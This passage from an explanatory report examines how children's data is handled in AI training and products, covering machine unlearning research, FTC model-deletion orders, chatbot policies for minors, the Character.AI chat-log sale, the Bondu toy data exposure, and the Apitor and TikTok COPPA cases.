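With four groups, ten requests would affect about 3.8 groups on average, or nearly all of them. With twenty groups, the requests would affect a smaller share, but each model would learn from only ten hours of speech and would probably make many more mistakes. The company must also keep each child's recordings in one group, or a single request could affect every group.

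#### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods change the finished model's parameters so that it stops producing the unwanted information but otherwise works as before. They require far less computation than retraining, but the developer then has to show that the information is gone from the model, not just that it no longer appears in its ordinary output.

*TOFU* (2024), a benchmark by Maini, Feng and colleagues, resembles a series of deletion requests from individuals. They trained models on facts about 200 invented writers and then tried to remove some of them. Because the writers don't exist, they could compare the result with a model that had never seen those facts. None of the methods they tried came close to matching that model. In *MUSE* (2024), Shi, Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on news articles and Harry Potter books. Most of the methods reduced the model's ability to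 quote the text or answer questions about it, but only one left no strong signs that the text had been in the training data. The methods also tended to damage the model's other abilities and worked poorly when deletion requests came one after another.

Routine engineering can restore information that a model seemed to have unlearned. Developers often compress a model by storing each parameter less precisely, for example to fit it on a tablet. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place before compression and 83% after it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) found that a little further training restored 88% of the model's original accuracy on supposedly removed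 facts. A reading company that unlearned the girl's data, then compressed the model and updated it next term, might reverse the unlearning without noticing.

One more thorough method is to train a fresh model to imitate one that has been through unlearning, which makes hidden traces less likely to carry over. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues found that the new model resisted attempts to recover what had been removed about as well as a model retrained on clean data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. This is an improvement, but a company willing to use 80% of the computation might as well retrain and be certain that the deleted data has no influence.

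These experiments used text, but Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *Speech Unlearning*, found speech considerably harder to unlearn than text or images, which makes deletion harder for voice assistants and reading tutors. Developers can reduce the problem in advance by training with differential privacy, so that the model depends very little on any one child's data and there is little to unlearn.

### Is destroying the model a good remedy?

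The argument for model deletion is that companies could otherwise profit from unlawful training. A company can collect children's data, build a product, delete the data when a regulator intervenes and keep the product. A fine could take away the profit, but a penalty worth 35 minutes of revenue is too small to do so. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel regard model destruction as a powerful deterrent because complex models can take years and millions of dollars to build and are hard to replace.

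The FTC can get remedies in a settlement that a court might not order. The companies in these cases agreed to the terms, so no judge has had to decide after a contested trial whether the agency has the power to demand them, and a company with a valuable enough model has good reason to contest that power in court.

Compliance with a deletion order is hard to verify. The WW order relied on a sworn statement, which exposes executives to prosecution if they lie but doesn't help anyone detect the lie. Regulators could ask an auditor to inspect training records, storage and the models in use. Testing the model's outputs is a poor substitute, because failing to extract a child's data doesn't prove that the developer never used them.

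It is harder to decide when destroying a model is proportionate. The words "in whole or in part" set no minimum, so read literally, they could require the destruction of a recogniser trained on a million lawful recordings because one child's recording was collected unlawfully. People who depend on that recogniser, including disabled children, would lose it for almost no gain in privacy. But exempting any model in which children's data are a small share would favour the largest developers, who could add enough lawful data to qualify. Destruction suits a model built mainly from unlawfully collected data, as a weight-loss model trained on data from Kurbo's users would be. For a large general model, a regulator could order retraining without the data by a fixed date and set a penalty that reflects what the company gained in the meantime.

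Destroying a model may leave behind other models derived from it. Developers routinely train small models on the outputs of large ones, and customers adapt copies for their own products. If a company has published the parameters, it can't recall them. An order against models developed "using" children's data might not cover a model trained only on another model's outputs. The definition in the Alexa order is broad enough to include services improved with such data, but the FTC applied it to a ban on future use. To cover derived models, a regulator would need to combine that definition with the duty to destroy in the WW order, and would need the company's records of which models it had built from which.

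## How do toys, voice assistants and chatbots handle children's data?

A parent can usually find out what a chatbot company promises to do with a child's messages, but not whether it does so. The six widely used products in the table have quite different policies. Companies revise their policies often, so each row gives the date of the one it describes.

| Product | Minimum age | Parental controls | Do minors' conversations train models by default? | Retention and opt-out | Policy date |
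|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | Linked accounts, quiet hours, safety alerts | Yes | Kept until the user deletes them, then for up to 30 days; the teenager or a linked parent can switch training off | January 2026 |
| Gemini | 13 in most countries, or younger with a parent-managed account | A parent can switch Gemini off on a managed account | No, unless a teenager turns on activity saving | About 72 hours with saving off, 18 months by default with it on | 2025 |
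| Meta AI | 13 | Meta announced topic summaries for parents and paused teenagers' access to AI characters | Unclear; the exclusion Meta announced in Europe covers minors' public posts | Users can delete chats; Europeans can object to training | April 2025 to January 2026 |
| Claude | 18 | None | Minors may not use it | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | September 2025 |
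| Character.AI | 13, or 16 in the EU | Weekly activity email | Its terms allowed training on chats; minors' open-ended chats ended in November 2025 | The company stored every exchange | November 2025 |
| Alexa with a child profile | None, but a parent must consent for under-13s | Parents can review and delete recordings, or choose not to save them | Yes, once a parent consents | Kept until a parent deletes them or the profile goes unused for 18 months | July 2023 |

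A 14-year-old who never opens her settings helps to train ChatGPT but not Gemini. OpenAI lets a parent switch training off, but only if the teenager agrees to link her account to the parent's. Google keeps training off for her by default, so nobody in the family needs to know about the setting.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has the highest minimum age and closes accounts it identifies as belonging to minors. But a 16-year-old who claims to be 18 and isn't detected gets the adult settings. If she leaves training switched on, Anthropic can keep her chats for up to five years.

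Amazon's terms for Alexa reflect the court order that ended its COPPA case in 2023. Since then, the amended COPPA Rule has banned indefinite retention, so Amazon probably can't keep recordings of a child who still uses Alexa just because no parent has deleted them.

### Which promises have outsiders checked?

Outsiders can test a parental control by using it. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa) describes how the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT's safety alerts in October 2026. Its researchers created four accounts for supposed 13-year-olds, one each in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account. From each account, they asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions about eating disorders, drugs, and suicide and self-harm.

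The British and Irish parents' accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian accounts received none in at least five days of checking. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings, and objected that researchers do not apply this method consistently across AI products. Four accounts are too few to show how often alerts fail, but the test shows that linking accounts doesn't guarantee a warning.

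The alerts also reduce teenagers' privacy. OpenAI's software has to scan their messages for signs of danger, and trained staff review what it finds before deciding whether to contact the parent. The parent receives a warning but not the conversation. According to Brinsa, testers at Common Sense Media found in October that ChatGPT alerted parents only if the teenager had a well-established account and had raised such subjects over several weeks. The quick warnings in Britain and Ireland don't fit that pattern. If the system relies on chat history, a family that deletes old chats for privacy could make an alert less likely.

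Nobody outside a company can reliably run a similar test to find out what data it trains on. When Google promises not to train on a ten-year-old's chats, her parents have to trust the company unless a regulator inspects its training records.

A court can also require a company to keep data it has promised to delete. In May 2025 a federal court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered most consumer accounts, and OpenAI had to keep saving these chats until late September. A teenager who deleted a conversation that summer could reasonably have expected it to be gone within 30 days, but OpenAI had to keep it if the order covered the account.

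### What happens to the chats if the company fails?

Giella reports that Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025. The company still had their earlier conversations. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* notes that users talk to the company's characters for weeks or months and that it stores every exchange on its servers. This archive became an asset the company could sell when it went bankrupt.

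The state attorneys general who oppose the sale point out that the company had told users it would not sell their personal information. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to honour deletion requests, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). It could also resell the data. The records include IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the court has ordered an independent expert, a consumer privacy ombudsman, to review any sale of user data.

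On 2 December, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs, a newly formed company, had won the auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney will pay $20 million for some legal claims and a licence to some of the technology. Character.AI says the deal is not a sale of user data to a data buyer, because Smirks and Pangs will keep the service running and existing users will keep their chat histories. It also says the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or the associated data.

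This would keep about 2.1 million of the 21 million American accounts out of the sale. But it depends on the ages Character.AI has on record, so the account of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 would probably be transferred with the adults' accounts. The buyer would also get the company's AI models, including anything they learned from minors' conversations before the ban. The court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

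### The FTC's questions to chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots, when acting as companions, affect children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

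Most of the FTC's questions concern safety, such as how the companies test for harm and enforce age limits. The two more relevant to data are how each company makes money from users' engagement and how it uses or shares personal information from conversations. A full answer to the second would have to cover any use of that information to train models.

The FTC does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. Its orders can compel companies to give it details that their privacy policies omit, but parents can't learn from those details until the agency reports on them. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) describes subpoenas from a separate inquiry.

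### From a toy's microphone to a language model

An AI toy usually has too little computing power to run a large model, so it sends a child's words over the internet. Suppose a six-year-old asks her stuffed dinosaur why the moon follows the car. The toy records the question and sends it to the toy maker's servers. A speech service turns the audio into text. The toy maker adds background about the child and sends it with the text to a company that runs a language model. The model's answer comes back as text, and software turns it into speech in the dinosaur's voice.

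| Company | What it receives | Permission under COPPA |
|---|---|---|
| Toy maker | The recording, the transcript and the child's profile | A parent's verifiable consent before the first conversation |
| Speech service | The recording | The same consent is enough if the service only transcribes; a separate one if it trains on the audio |
| Model provider | The child's words, her profile and earlier conversations | The same consent is enough if the provider only answers; a separate one if it trains on the text |

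Under the GDPR, the speech service or the model provider would need its own legal ground to train its models on the child's words.

Whether children's conversations can be used to train AI therefore depends heavily on the toy maker's contract with its AI provider. OpenAI has not trained on business customers' data by default since March 2023. Google's terms exclude training on data sent through the paid version of its Gemini programming interface, but in most countries they allow it for the free version. A small toy company that built its product on the free version could be disclosing children's conversations for AI training without realising it.

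#### The Bondu exposure

Bondu sells AI stuffed toys for children aged three to nine. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, Thacker (2026) describes how he and another security researcher looked into the company after a neighbour pre-ordered two of the toys. They found that anyone with a Google account could log in to the company's administration panel, which they had first assumed was a page for parents.

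The panel gave the researchers access to every stored conversation between a child and a toy. It also showed children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes, the names of family members, and goals that parents had set for their children. The researchers could see each toy's approximate location and could have changed its software. A separate flaw let them retrieve any child's profile by guessing an identification number. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that more than 50,000 chat logs were exposed.

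The researchers emailed Bondu's support team on the afternoon of 10 January 2026, contacted the chief executive on LinkedIn an hour later, and then sent him a full report. Bondu took the panel offline ten minutes after that and fixed the flaws by the next day. It told the researchers that its access records showed no unauthorised visits except theirs.

Thacker found that Bondu used OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini, and that its servers apparently added the child's profile and previous conversations to the instructions they sent to the model. The toy needs some of this data to remember, for example, that a girl has a brother called Sam. But storing it made the exposure much worse, because a stranger could read months of a child's conversations alongside her name and birthday. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Google trained models on these conversations.

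Bondu automatically deleted audio recordings after a set period, which Thacker praises. This protected the children's voices, but the company kept the transcripts. A toy maker that wants to limit the damage from a leak has to set a deletion date for transcripts too, and decide how much information the toy needs to store. For example, the company could store "has a brother called Sam" and delete the conversation in which a child mentioned him.

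Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire wrote to Bondu to ask how the exposure happened, who can see the data, and whether the company had used AI tools to write the faulty software. Axios' *Senator presses AI toy company on child data privacy* (2026) quotes Bondu's website, which promised that access was "strictly limited to authorized core team members". Thacker reports that the whole team had access because they shared customer support work. Both statements may be true in a small company, but a parent reading the website would not expect the whole team to have access.

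#### Apitor's robots

Apitor, a Chinese company, sells robot toys that children aged 6 to 14 program through a free app. In September 2025 the FTC announced a case against the company over location data. Android users had to turn on location sharing to connect the toy. The app included JPush, a ready-made software component, and sent children's precise locations to the servers of JPush's developer, which could use the data for any purpose, including advertising.

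Apitor had not told parents or asked for their consent, although its privacy policies claimed that it complied with COPPA. The FTC stressed that a children's service needs a parent's consent even when another company collects the data. Many small toy makers build their apps from other companies' components, so they need to know what data each component sends and where.

The settlement included a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because Apitor could not pay. Apitor neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Bitdefender's *Parents warned that robot toys spied on children's location without consent*. Apitor must check that any outside software in its app complies with COPPA, and must delete the data it collected unlawfully unless it notifies parents and gets their consent.

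The terms the FTC announced apply to Apitor's data. They do not require JPush's developer to delete its copies, and they do not mention models. If the developer had trained an advertising model on children's locations, the terms would not have affected that model.

### The TikTok settlement

The largest recent COPPA case concerns the video app TikTok. The main allegation is that the company knew it had many users under 13 and treated them as older, and a chatbot company could face the same allegation. TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly, had paid $5.7 million in 2019 to settle an earlier case, and a court order required it to comply with COPPA from then on.

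In August 2024 the Justice Department sued TikTok and its owner ByteDance, alleging that they had broken both that order and COPPA. TikTok offered under-13s a restricted version called Kids Mode, which was supposed to collect less data. According to MediaPost's *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M* (2026), the government alleged that children could avoid Kids Mode and open ordinary accounts. One way was to sign up with a Google or Instagram account, which let them skip TikTok's age question. The government also alleged that TikTok made it hard for parents to have accounts deleted and often ignored their requests. Staff checking whether accounts belonged to children allegedly spent an average of five to seven seconds on each.

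The Justice Department (2026) announced a $400 million settlement with TikTok on 21 August 2026. TikTok would pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million when a court cancelled the 2019 order. No court had decided whether TikTok broke the law. A judge rejected the settlement in September, so these terms are not final.

The announced terms don't require TikTok to delete children's data, change its recommendation algorithm or limit training. This matters because the algorithm learns from what users watch, so if children under 13 held ordinary accounts, it very probably learned from them too. WW, by contrast, had to destroy any models built with children's data from Kurbo, a far smaller service.

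The Justice Department argued that TikTok had changed its ownership, management and privacy practices since 2024, and that a settlement avoided years of litigation. These are reasonable grounds for accepting less than the government might have won at trial, but they don't explain why it should also release TikTok from the 2019 order, which it had just accused the company of breaking. The change of ownership was also a good opportunity to deal with the algorithm. TikTok's new American joint venture said in January 2026 that it would retrain the recommender on American users' data, so the government could have asked the venture to exclude data from accounts it knew or suspected belonged to children under 13.

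### The people who never signed up

A chatbot account usually has one main user, but a smart speaker or toy records whoever is nearby. A father may have agreed to Alexa's terms and created a profile for his daughter. Her brother, her grandmother and a visiting friend haven't agreed to those terms, and the friend's parents may not know the device exists.

COPPA works badly when a friend comes over and plays with a child's toy. The toy's maker must treat every user as a child and get consent from that child's own parent, but its sign-up process reaches only the family that bought the toy, and they can't consent for someone else's child. In practice, the company won't know the friend was there unless she says her name.

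COPPA doesn't protect adults whose voices are recorded, though other laws may. Some American states, including California and Washington, require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it. Several children used such laws to sue Amazon over Alexa recordings. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that they could go to court, even though their parents had accepted terms that required arbitration. In Europe, a parent can rely on the GDPR's household exemption for their own use of the speaker, but Amazon can't, so it also needs a legal ground for processing the voices of other adults in the home, such as a grandmother.

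Devices also record when nobody is talking to them. Most smart speakers listen for a wake word, such as "Alexa", and start sending audio when they detect it. In 2020 researchers at Northeastern University and Imperial College London played television programmes to smart speakers and found that the speakers woke by mistake between 1.5 and 19 times a day on average, depending on the device.

**Child profiles.** A profile lets a company apply stricter rules to a child's recordings and lets a parent find and delete them. To do this on a shared speaker, the company must work out who is talking, usually by comparing the voice with a stored voiceprint. For example, a girl's toy might hear 60 remarks from her and 40 from other people. If the software recognises 90% of hers and mistakes 10% of the others for hers, and the toy maker keeps only what it attributes to her, it will store 54 of her remarks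 and four from other people, rather than all 40 of theirs. But the company will also hold the girl's voiceprint, which is more sensitive than most of what she said, and the software will probably make more mistakes with a sister who sounds like her.

A push-to-talk toy, which records only while someone holds a button, needs no voiceprint, and the television can't wake it. The button also gives visitors a signal they can understand. However, a four-year-old may forget to let go, and her friend can press the button just as easily. Push-to-talk suits toys better than kitchen speakers, which people often use when their hands are full.

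A company that deletes each recording as soon as it has answered the request protects everyone in the room without having to identify them. Under COPPA's exception for short voice requests, it also doesn't need parental consent, as long as it collects nothing else personal. The company must delete the transcript too, or it will keep the same conversation in a form that is easier to search. It also loses recordings it might have used to improve its speech recognition.

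For a toy, a button combined with immediate deletion protects more people than a child profile does, and it works even if the parents never open the app. The drawback is that the toy can't remember yesterday's conversation. A toy maker could offer memory as a separate choice and store a few facts on the toy itself, where a parent could read and erase them.
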